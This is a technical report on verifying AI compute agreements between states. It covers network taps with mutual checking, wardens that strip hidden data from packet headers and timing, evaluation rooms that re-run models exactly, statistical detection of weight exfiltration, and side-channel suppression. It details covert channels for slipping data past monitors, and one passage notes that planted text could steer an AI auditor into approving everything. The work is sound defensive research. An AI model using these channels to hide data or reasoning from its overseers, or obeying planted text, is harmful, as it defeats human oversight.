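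Baker and colleagues try to avoid depending on whether the chips can be trusted by proposing six largely independent layers of verification: functions in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each could eventually verify compliance on its own, and each could catch violations that others missed. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. If all three relied on the same compromised chip, that chance could be as high as 50%, so the layers need different suppliers and different kinds of evidence.

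The human layers are useful here because they do not depend on hardware. One specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Developing a leading model also takes a large staff. Google's paper on its Gemini models listed 1,254 contributors, any of whom might report a violation. A government could guard against this by using a small, carefully chosen group, and AI may reduce the number of people it needs. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how reliable these layers are. They also expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

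Harack and colleagues, who estimate five years of serious effort, are also optimistic in the longer term. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and four of them, including the one by Harack and colleagues, combine instruments on and off the chip. Cankaya could reply that five years is too long to wait, given how fast AI is developing. But the two positions are compatible if states start with equipment they can add to existing clusters and use built-in functions as extra evidence once those functions improve.

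Scher and Thiergart think most technical methods need years of research, but they emphasise that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. Inspectors who live near a data centre and can enter at any time depend less on their instruments than inspectors who only receive signed messages abroad. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include inspectors on site. However, the host then has to admit more foreigners to buildings where it keeps some of its most valuable secrets.

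If even this leaves too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is for the host to switch the chips off while inspectors check that they stay off. This is expensive for the host, which gives it a reason to accept better instruments that would let permitted work continue. But it makes measurement much easier. A power meter that is wrong by 5% reveals little about what 10,000 working chips are doing, but it is accurate enough to show that they are off, provided inspectors have made sure there is no second power supply.

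## Network taps whose output both sides can check

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would let permitted work continue while inspectors collect a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the cluster. A secret computation is of little use to the host unless its results leave the cluster. If the host can later show that permitted work accounts for all the traffic, that traffic cannot have included the results of forbidden work.

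The gateway contains processors from both sides, and neither side has to trust the other's. Each side receives a copy of the other's output and checks it on its own equipment. Most of the parts can be bought, but the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation.

### Copying light with glass

Data centres send data over longer distances as pulses of light in glass fibres, and a passive splitter copies these pulses. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer melts two fibres together so that part of the light in one leaks into the other, and both then carry the same pulses, but dimmer. The splitter has no transistors or software, and because glass is transparent, either side can examine it under a microscope. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, by Cankaya, calls the approach "watching the watchers".

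Suppose the inspectors' processor sends a hash down a fibre. A splitter gives the host a copy of the pulses, and the host, which has the original data, computes the hash itself. If the two hashes match, the host knows that those pulses contained only the hash. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops the host from sending light back through its branch to disturb the signal.

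A data diode makes a whole link one-way. In Cankaya's version, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The inspectors could use such a link to send requests into the site without getting anything back through it. The host could add splitters to check that no light travels the wrong way.

### Hidden messages in headers and timing

Inspectors can later ask to see the contents of any message, so a host that wanted to get secret results out would hide them outside the contents. Networks send data in small packets, each with a header that contains addresses and other delivery information. The sender can choose some of this information freely. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a port number, which shows where replies should go. If it can choose among 28,232 ports, it can hide almost 15 bits in each connection.

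The gateway therefore includes an "active warden", a device that overwrites the free parts of each header. It sets unused padding to zero and replaces port numbers with random ones, keeping a table to translate them back when a reply arrives. Some header numbers have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. But if either side chose these numbers alone, it could hide a message in them.

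The two sides choose the numbers together, by a method called a coin-flip protocol:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other side only its hash.
2. When both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against the hash.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

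The numbers used in practice would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from the hashes. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to fix its number before it sees the other's. However, the side that reveals its number last can work out the result first and, if it is inconvenient, pretend that its device has failed, so the parties would need to limit such failures.

The devices prepare the numbers in bulk to avoid delays, and the warden uses them in order. Each side watches the warden's output through a splitter and checks that the warden has put the right number in the right place, so neither side needs to trust the warden.

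A host could also send information by releasing packets slightly early or late, or by changing the light in a way that the inspectors' detector ignores. Cankaya cites a calculation that timing alone could carry up to about 82,000 bits per second on a one-gigabit link. To prevent both, the warden turns the incoming light into an electrical signal, holds the packets for about 10 milliseconds and sends them on a fixed schedule with its own laser, so the host's changes to the timing and the light are not passed on.

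The order of the packets can still carry a message. Ten packets for ten customers can leave in 3.6 million orders, enough to encode 21 bits. Cankaya and colleagues would fix the order in which connections take turns and the number of packets each may send in a 10-millisecond window. The host could then signal through packet order only by opening and closing connections.

### How each side checks the other

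The inspectors' hash processor reads the contents of the packets and computes one hash for each group of them. The host has most reason to fear this component because it reads the traffic in plain text. The host therefore controls the processor's output through its own re-timer, which sends the hashes on with a new laser, on a schedule that the processor cannot influence.

The host could use the re-timer to alter the hashes. To detect this, a splitter after the re-timer returns a copy to the inspectors' processor, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

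| Part | Whose equipment | Possible abuse | Who would notice, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters and isolators | Either side's, open to both for inspection | Extra components that divert data | Either side, under a microscope or in a laboratory |
| Warden | Neither side has to trust it | Hidden data left in the headers | Either side, by comparing the headers with the agreed numbers |
| Hash processor | The inspectors' | The host's secrets sent in place of hashes | The host, by recomputing every hash |
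| Re-timer for the hashes | The host's | Altered or missing hashes | The inspectors' processor, from its copy |

The host controls the re-timer, so it could hold each batch of hashes until its own results matched. If it just checked a copy, it would discover a false hash only after the hash had left. Even then, a thief would need about 31 billion false hashes to send a terabyte of model weights, and the host should notice the first one.

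Because all traffic passes through the gateway, the host might also worry that the gateway could change the data, such as by inserting harmful examples into a training run. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests fitting splitters before and after any device that forwards traffic, so that the host can compare what went in with what came out.

The hashes still have to reach the inspectors' government, and a host that controlled the line out of the building could drop some of them. Cankaya suggests that the taps could also sign a running summary of all the hashes, which would reveal any missing ones.

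### One request, from arrival to challenge

Suppose that in March a customer asks a chatbot to write an advertisement for a bakery.

1. The request arrives encrypted. A computer at the edge of the host's network decrypts it and passes it through the gateway, which rewrites the header, hashes the contents and forwards the request to the chips.
2. The model writes an answer of 120 tokens (words or parts of words). It sends each one in its own packet, because customers like to see the text appear as the model writes it.
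3. The hash processor takes packets in groups of 150. The advertisement fills 120 places, and the first 30 tokens of another customer's answer fill the rest. The processor computes one hash for the whole group.
4. The hash passes through the host's re-timer. Both sides store it and note when it arrived. The gateway adds no time of its own, since somebody could hide information in the last digits.
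5. The host recomputes the hash, stores both customers' requests and answers, and records which parts of the answers the hash covers.

The inspectors now have 64 hexadecimal characters, which don't reveal that the requests concern a bakery. In June they pick this hash at random from their records and send it through a data diode to the evaluation room, an isolated set of computers inside the host's site. The host supplies the two requests, the answers and the software settings it used. The room's computers rebuild the 150 packets and hash them again, then rerun the model to check whether it produces the same answers.

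If the host cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the host may have lied about the work or something may have gone wrong with the equipment.

The inspectors might also try guessing the contents, as described earlier. Each token is one of about 200,000 possibilities, so if each hash covered a single token and the rest of the packet was predictable, they could make a table of all the hashes and use it to read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try all plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, and suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet.

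Ten tokens may be too few for predictable text. If a good language model could narrow each token down to ten candidates, there would be only 10 billion sequences, and the chip in their example could try them all in a fraction of a second. Their other suggestion, to hash at least 100 packets together, is much safer, because even with ten candidates per token, 100 tokens would give 10<sup>100</sup> combinations.

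### Storage, delay and cost

Cankaya and colleagues base their storage estimate on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging, so the cluster sends out 40 gigabytes a second. The host would have to store about 1.26 million terabytes of records a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. This covers one copy, without spare disks or the computers to run them.

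The inspectors would need 200 petabytes of storage a year if every packet had its own hash, but only about 1.3 petabytes, or 48 disks, if every 150 packets shared one. The host could also save space, because nearly all of each packet's 200 bytes are standard packaging that a program can rebuild from the tokens.

Holding packets for 10 milliseconds would probably not bother customers, because the model already takes about 30 milliseconds to produce each token. The same delay on the links between chips would badly slow a training run, which is one reason the gateway sits at the edge of the cluster.

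Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. For a full-scale system, Cankaya estimates the cost of equipment for a cluster of 200,000 chips, assuming 100 times the traffic its customers should generate. About 150 configurable processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each would cost $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the cluster's $9.3 billion price. The estimate leaves out guards and cameras, which could easily cost more than this equipment.

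### What could still get out

Even when everything works, a host could hide some information in traffic that passes every check. The table gives Cankaya and colleagues' estimates of how much, and adds how long a terabyte of model weights would take to leave by each route.

| Hiding place | Capacity | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in answers, from 200,000 fully used chips | 40 million bits a second | A little over 2 days |
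| Number of packets in each window of a 100-gigabit link, if the host can vary it | 1,900 bits a second | About 130 years |
| Faked hardware failures, on 200,000 chips | About 1,000 bits a day | About 22 million years |

The wording of answers leaves the most room for hidden data because models choose their words partly at random. Inspectors who know the random numbers can repeat most of these choices, but they must accept some deviations because machines round slightly differently. Cankaya and colleagues assume that this leaves about 0.1 bits of freedom per token. That is little for one answer, but the cluster produces 400 million tokens a second, so the total is about 40 million bits a second. The gateway therefore offers weak protection against the theft of a secretly trained model unless the evaluation room can repeat the work exactly.

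The slow routes matter when the secret is short. A thousand bits a day can carry about 125 characters of text, which could be a password or the answer to a military question. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can stop every bit. They hope to make it impossible to get large results out, and to leave small ones to other checks, such as measuring whether the chips did more work than the host declared.

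Another difficulty is the traffic other than customers' answers, such as engineers' remote logins, files loaded by servers, and machines' temperature reports. Suppose each of 100,000 chips reports its temperature once a second to a tenth of a degree, and the host can choose the last digit freely. Each reading would hide about 3.3 bits, so together the readings would carry a terabyte of hidden data in about nine months. The inspectors can't show that a digit is false by repeating a computation, because the true temperature depends on the weather and the cooling system.

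Cankaya proposes restricting such traffic by rule, for example by allowing only rounded summaries at fixed times. Cankaya estimates that under strict rules the remaining routes together might carry about 100 bits a second, but calls the figures behind this estimate "informed guesses at best". No public data existed on what leaves a real AI data centre.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that measures unexplained traffic. Inspectors challenge the host to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message. This seems more realistic than requiring the host to explain every bit, though the parties would have to agree on how much unexplained information to allow.

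### Work whose results stay inside

The gateway records what enters the cluster but does not remove hidden instructions. A customer's photograph could contain a coded order to start a training run, and altering every photograph and question to prevent this might spoil the service. Cankaya states that the design stops results from leaving but does not stop secret work from taking place.

This is a serious gap if the result is a model. A host could train one in secret, leave it on the cluster's disks and send nothing out. If the host later left the agreement and expelled the inspectors, it would have the finished model immediately. Inspectors could make this harder with the memory challenges described earlier, which show whether a server has room for undeclared data.

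They could also tap the links inside the cluster. The traffic there is too heavy to record in full, so Cankaya would put a splitter on every fibre between groups of servers and use an optical switch to pick one fibre at a time at random, which the host could not predict. Training exchanges data between groups so often that even sparse sampling should detect a long training run. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 for a group of 256 chips worth $12 million.

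However, chips in the same rack usually exchange data through copper wires, and a glass splitter cannot copy signals from copper. A tap for copper would need help from the companies that make the networking chips, and Cankaya expects at least a year's work before anyone could manufacture it. Racks are also growing, and Cankaya expects a planned Nvidia rack, the NVL576, to be able to train what counted as a leading model in early 2026 without sending any of this data outside the rack. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own chips in a single unit, so taps between units would miss training done within a single unit.

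Taps also do not help with data centres that inspectors have not found. A reader raised this problem in response to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's draft, and the reply treated it as mainly political and outside the scope of the design.

### What engineers have tested and built

A splitter takes light away from the working link, and fast links can tolerate little loss. If 10% of the light goes to the copy, the receiver on the copy has to read a signal a tenth as strong as the original. Ordinary connectors also lose light. Corning, which makes optical fibre, tested 400-gigabit transceivers with its own tap module and warned designers to allow for losses in the rest of the cabling. One common type of connection loses 0.6 decibels, or about 13% of the light, which is more than the splitter takes in this example.

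Cankaya calculates that links between groups of servers could usually spare 5% or 10% of their light, but that many short links within a group could not. Measurements from Meta's data centres show that the light reaching receivers varies a lot, so even a small loss would make some weak links fail. Lost light is mainly a problem for taps inside the cluster. At the cluster's edge, the gateway receives the signal and sends it on at full strength, and its designers can choose lasers bright enough to split.

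The engineering firm Amodo Design has compared tap designs for light loss, reliability and delay. According to Cankaya's 2026 overview, Amodo was still investigating whether splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after an appeal by AI company employees in July 2026, describes a pilot the firm is building that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

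| Component | Progress |
|---|---|
| Passive splitters | On sale in very large numbers |
| Taps that copy and time-stamp traffic | In use, for example at stock exchanges |
| Warden that one owner trusts | Researchers at Rice University built one from a reprogrammed network switch |
| Warden hardwired into a configurable chip, without software | Nobody has made one |
| The complete gateway with mutual checking | Software simulation |
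| Taps combined with repeated computation | Pilot under construction |

The Rice warden is good evidence that a device can rewrite headers and adjust timing at high speed. It handled a 100-gigabit link and up to 200,000 connections at once, but its designers assumed that everyone trusted whoever ran it. Cankaya and colleagues tested their version in a Python program at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than their example cluster would need. A program like this can show that the steps fit together, but not whether real lasers leak information or whether a skilled attacker could bypass the splitters.

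Progress on the remaining parts appears slow. In its review of the work needed for a US–Chinese agreement, Amodo graded work on making network traffic reproducible as "not started" and work on wardens as "not on track", according to *Fides*, an open-source program for experimenting with packet hashing. Amodo has had more success with a simpler device that limits how fast servers can exchange data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a working prototype.

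### Installing, powering and replacing the devices

The gateway would stay on the site for years, unlike a chemical inspector's analyser. Cankaya lists the gateway's installation and power supply among the open questions.

Neither side has to open the other's processors before installation, which removes much of the conflict over who handles an instrument last. The host can treat the inspectors' hash processor as hostile, provided it can communicate only through the host's re-timer. But somebody could still smuggle in a counterfeit device or add a hidden radio. Cankaya would keep the taps and the vehicles that carry them under watch all the way to the site. Engineers from both sides would presumably have to be there when anyone connects a cable, since a single fibre bypassing the gateway would defeat it.

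Fitting a gateway means disconnecting the fibre, and a broken gateway would cut the cluster off from its customers. In Cankaya's example, a group of chips earns about $100,000 a day. If the group has 256 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about $1.6 million for every hour offline. The host would want a spare gateway that could take over at once, and the inspectors would want to be sure that the spare was just as secure. A switch that bypassed a faulty gateway would keep the cluster online, but the inspectors would have no record of the traffic that passed in the meantime.

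A device can send a message through its power cable by varying how much electricity it uses. Cankaya ranks power lines and radio as the unintended channels with the highest capacity, and recommends filtering the cables and jamming radio signals. Manufacturers make special filters for secret facilities, but in small numbers and mostly by hand. A battery between the mains and the gateway might also smooth out the variations, though someone would have to check the battery too.

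Guards and cameras protect everything else. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the cables, the outer perimeter, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals or sounds and send the inspectors only an alarm. Because guards can take bribes, Cankaya suggests teams of guards from varied backgrounds who watch each other.

Splitters and other simple parts should be easy to swap, so that either side can demand one at any time and take it to a laboratory, which can cut it open because a replacement is cheap. The host also has little reason to keep a used splitter, because plain glass stores no data. Inspectors could pick the parts at random, as with the warhead detectors.

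The hash processor is harder to replace. It has handled the host's data in plain text, so the host would probably insist on destroying it on site. The inspectors then could not take it home to check whether somebody had tampered with it, for instance to make it skip certain packets. The best protection Cankaya proposes against tampering is to build each tap from several small processors from different suppliers, which compute the same hashes and check each other. A cheat would have to alter all of them in the same way while the guards were watching.

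### False alarms

Changing even one bit of a packet makes the hash fail to match, so a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory produces the same mismatch as a host that replaces the whole message. Hashing packets in groups of 150, Cankaya and colleagues' example cluster would produce about 42 trillion hashes a year. Even if only one hash in a trillion went wrong, that would leave about 42 unexplained mismatches a year.

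The design makes many of these easier to resolve, because the host recomputes every hash as it leaves. An honest host would notice a mismatch at once and could report it while both sides still had the evidence. A host that said nothing until the inspectors challenged the hash months later would look much more suspicious. But disks fail, so an honest host might lose the records for a hash that was correct when it left.

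Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of acting on ambiguous evidence. But a host that could blame every mismatch on a fault could cheat with little fear of being caught. Somebody could also cause faults on purpose to leak information, since each fault can carry a bit of it. The two sides would need to measure how often honest equipment fails, set a limit, and agree in advance what the host must disclose if faults exceed it. They would also need a way to raise the alarm when their processors disagree, and Cankaya has not yet found one secure enough against a hostile state.

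## Examining the records inside the host's air gap

A matching hash shows that the host has provided the original records, but somebody still has to check them. The records contain customers' conversations, and checking them requires the model's weights, so the host will not let either leave the site. The inspectors would not rely on the host's computers. Cankaya's evaluation room therefore has its own air gap, inside which computers belonging to different parties examine the same records and release a verdict only if they agree. Nobody has built such a room, but researchers have tested the step it depends on most, repeating an AI model's work and getting the same result.

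### Three systems that have to agree

The room contains at least three small computer systems, which might fit into three server racks. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party, such as a neutral state, trusts the third. Each system is its owner's trusted computing base, the hardware and software the owner must be able to rely on for its own security. Glass splitters give all three the same inputs and copy their outputs, so the systems can compare results before anything leaves the room.

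As with the taps, Cankaya would use parts from separate suppliers, and the three systems would share as little code as possible. They must still produce identical verdicts, which is feasible if a verdict is very short. A short verdict also leaves little space for a hidden message.

A challenge has seven steps:

1. The inspectors send in the hashes they have chosen, through a one-way link. The gateway cuts the traffic into pieces without regard to its content, so they usually choose a run of hashes long enough to contain whole requests and answers. The host can help by labelling which hashes belong to an answer and which to, say, a file download.
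2. The host supplies the original data, its labels and the settings it used for the computation.
3. Each system hashes the data, reassembles the requests and answers, and checks the labels.
4. Each system runs the model again.
5. Each system checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The systems compare their verdicts.
7. If they agree, the verdict leaves through equipment that removes hidden signals, and both sides receive a copy. When everything is in order, it contains only the hashes that the inspectors sent in. Otherwise it can also point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

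A challenge can end early in three ways. As in the bakery example, the host fails if its records are missing or do not match the hashes, and the two sides investigate if the model produces a different answer. They also investigate if the three systems disagree, and in that case no verdict is released from the room.

The number of challenges needed depends on how small a share of false records the inspectors want to detect, and barely on the size of the cluster. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random challenges have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the cluster produced a million records or a trillion. The inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, so anyone falsifying a record today would have to anticipate tests that might be written two years later.

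### Fast chips that do not know the answer

Running a large model again takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to rule out hidden functions. Cankaya's solution is to withhold the host's claimed result from these chips. In each party's system, a simple and secure "instructor" receives the claim, passes only the inputs to an untrusted "executor" full of AI chips, and compares the executor's result with the claim. Because the executor never receives the claim, a sabotaged one can't just repeat it and has to do the calculation.

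The instructor's tasks, such as comparing bits and checking signatures, are simple enough for a small circuit. Cankaya cites a design called TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing any output. The sentry's prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

In this arrangement, the host supplies the inputs and could hide the answer in them for an executor with a suitable back door to find. The inspectors would be safer with chips from their own suppliers, and a cheat would also have to deceive the third party's system.

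A model writes one token at a time, but a checker can feed it the finished text and calculate every step at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times as fast. However, it requires giving the executor the text it is supposed to check. In Cankaya's example, the instructor gives the executor the text but withholds a set of the model's internal numbers, which the executor can produce only by running the model. The host would have to save a hash or compressed copy of those numbers when it first generated the text.

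### Why the same computation can give different answers

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order in which they are added. The software chooses that order partly according to the batch size, the number of requests the chip is handling together. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two possible tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment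 in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the token with the highest score.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated a model's answers with the same random numbers it had used to choose its words, and more than 98% of tokens matched. That was enough to detect a host running a version of the declared model that needs less computing power, which could free chips for secret work. They could tell a model from a copy with weights rounded to four bits almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or after only two if they had compressed records of the model's internal numbers. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest servers used two different types of chip, because honest results then varied more.

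A dishonest server could hide data in the remaining mismatches. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for one model with 30 billion weights, checking the answers on a separate server cut the information that could escape unnoticed by more than 99.5%. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, a newer model might have made the stolen one much less valuable.

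The most recent measurements show why an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, repeated 250 honest responses from each of four models. Only between 0.4% and 1.75% of the tokens differed, but because a response contains many tokens, between 41% and 87% of the responses had at least one mismatch.

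They instead add up evidence from many responses into a score, giving more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. The score starts at 1, rises after a suspicious response and falls after a normal one, and an alarm goes off if it reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for calibration errors raises the maximum risk of a false alarm to 1%.

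In tests, the method raised no false alarms and detected every simulated leak by an attacker who did not know the random numbers, typically after 6 to 14 responses. Some slow leaks by attackers who did know them went unnoticed for all 250 responses. This second case applies to AI inspections, because the host runs the model and knows the random numbers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such slow leaks might be useless for stealing weights but could still carry small secrets.

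### Repeating the work exactly

These statistical methods accept that some tokens will differ. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that this is often unnecessary. On Nvidia chips with standard software, repeated runs were identical to the last bit as long as the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. To repeat a computation exactly, the inspectors need to know:

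- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the host divided the work among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the host has to log one extra whole number per step. This supports Baker and colleagues, who earlier identified six obstacles to exact repetition and thought engineers could remove them all fairly easily.

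Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces how Nvidia chips round numbers. In a test on one block of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Inspectors could therefore check an American AI chip's computations on a processor they have better reasons to trust, without owning such a chip.

Rounding can help expose hidden work. If the host secretly processed an extra request alongside the declared ones, the real batch size would differ from the logged one, and rounding would usually change the results. But some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses software whose results do not depend on batch size. Such software makes repetition easier but removes this evidence, so an agreement might have to choose which matters more.

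The method does not yet cover everything inspectors would want to check. The program does not cover models that route each token through a few of many specialised parts, as most leading models do. Repeated runs of nearly all such models on real chips did match, however. The program also does not cover training, where software more often adds numbers in the order they arrive. Developers can avoid adding numbers this way, and some already do because it makes their work easier to reproduce.

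The computing power needed looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 responses a day from a large model would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitating the rounding. If 0.1% of the host's responses were false, this sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. However, that figure assumes the false responses are scattered at random, and the sample consists of 50 batches of 64. If the host grouped its false responses into whole batches, the sample would amount to only 50 independent checks, and the chance of catching the host on a given day would fall to about 5%. Taking each response from a different batch should solve this, because in Cankaya's experiments the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result.

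### Code that both sides have read

In the evaluation room, software does the job that a mass spectrometer does at a chemical plant, and both sides have to trust it. Software is easier to share than a physical instrument because both sides can keep a complete copy and study it for months, and neither can alter the other's. Harack points out that people can inspect code "down to the byte", while nobody can be sure what a human inspector will remember. The OPCW's decision leaves open who keeps the original of a notebook's software, but here both sides would keep it.

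After the two sides agree on the source code, each builds the program on its own computers. With a "reproducible build", the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same program, so the two sides can compare hashes to check that their copies match. Both then sign the program, and the room's systems run only programs with both signatures.

Someone could also tamper with the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it inserts a back door that appears nowhere in the source. If both sides used the same tampered compiler, their hashes would still match. Baker and colleagues therefore list a secure compiler among a verification system's requirements.

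Careful readers can also overlook mistakes. Formal proofs can rule out many of these, but Baker and colleagues describe them as laborious and hard to apply to complex software, though they expect AI may help. So it makes sense to start by proving the small programs that check signatures, compare results and control what leaves the room. If those are correct, a mistake in a larger program could still cause a wrong verdict, but it could not send out the weights. Cankaya wants three systems with little code in common, so the two sides may have to read three versions of some programs.

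Some rules are easy to check with code, such as whether a model is on an approved list, which only requires comparing hashes. Others require judgement, such as whether an answer helped somebody commit fraud. Baker and colleagues compare three options for examining the records. Fixed tests are predictable, but whoever writes them has to foresee every case. Human auditors can follow up what they find, but they may remember secrets after they leave. AI auditors could also follow up, and the host can wipe their memory afterwards, but it was unclear in 2025 when they would be reliable enough.

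An AI auditor would also need protection against the records it reads, since the host could plant text in them to make the auditor approve everything. Its answers need limits too, and Cankaya mentions a protocol called *Agentic Witnessing*, in which the auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 1,000 answers carry at most 250 bytes. But 256 true-or-false questions are enough to extract a 256-bit encryption key one bit at a time, so the host would have to approve the questions as well as limit their number.

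### Two organisations try it out

In a 2024 pilot, OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested how two organisations could agree on a program and run it on their data without showing that data to each other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Each organisation published a mock version of its data, with the same format but invented content. A researcher used the mock data to write a test program, and both organisations read the code and signed it. The real data was then encrypted and sent to a trusted execution environment on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The program ran, the researcher received the result, and the system shut down and deleted everything else.

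GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run. This might be a serious obstacle if every challenge in an evaluation room needed fresh approval, but reusing approved programs would avoid most of the delay.

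Trask and colleagues note that the researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The participants also had to trust Nvidia and Microsoft, which confirmed that the chip was running the right software. The test therefore shows that the procedure works between cooperative organisations, but provides little evidence on whether the procedure would withstand a hostile state.

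OpenMined later acknowledged that the 2024 test did not protect real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests that did. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. The tests ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chips' protections to keep their questions from Google.

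Harack considers this technology probably good enough for commercial models and ready for wide use. For state secrets, Harack would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China, and suggests moving the examination to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. There would be fewer buildings to guard than if every site had its own examination room, but the host's records would have to leave the site. Cankaya prefers to keep them there, whether or not they are encrypted.

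### What a slow leak can carry

Even with perfect software, information could leave the room through side channels, unintended paths such as radio emissions, sound or changes in power use. A leak of one bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits, or about 10.8 kilobytes, a day. How serious this is depends on the size of the secret.

| Leak rate | 256-bit encryption key | Two sentences (200 characters) | A terabyte of weights |
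|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 27 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 250 years |
| 1 million bits a second | Under a millisecond | 2 milliseconds | 3 months |

Only the fastest of these leaks could expose the weights. Slower ones could still expose a decryption key, which is all a thief would need if they already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

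The room therefore needs stricter protection against leaks than the cluster. Around the cluster, the inspectors mainly want to stop the host from sneaking the results of secret work past the network taps, and a leak of a few thousand bits per second is too slow for most such results. In the room, the inspectors' own programmable computers handle the host's weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter there. For example, three bits are enough to answer three yes-or-no questions about a military plan.

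### Sealing a building that already exists

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys how to limit leaks from an existing cluster to a few thousand bits per second. It starts from a formula in information theory for the most that any channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. If a cable lets through a range of 10,000 hertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, it can carry 10,000 bits a second. If the noise is 100 times stronger than the signal, it can carry only about 140. Defenders can therefore reduce the capacity by weakening the signal, adding noise, or both.

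| Path | Protection |
|---|---|
| Radio | Sheet-metal enclosure with bent ducts for air and cables; noise transmitters; sensors |
| Power cables | Filters, with added noise at the frequencies that filters let through |
| Sound and vibration | Metal sheets and air gaps between racks; vibration-damping mounts |
| Cooling water | Electrical grounding; a transparent tank in which the water falls through air |
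| Optical fibre | Inspectors' equipment that receives the light and sends the data on with a new laser |
| Hidden devices | Unannounced inspections; dismantling of randomly chosen equipment |
| Drilling from below | A toughened glass plate under each rack, which shatters if anyone drills into it |

Noise could also hide a forbidden signal from the sensors. The noise transmitters can pause at unpredictable moments so the sensors can check for signals, or the sensors can subtract the noise, because the inspectors know exactly what noise they are transmitting.

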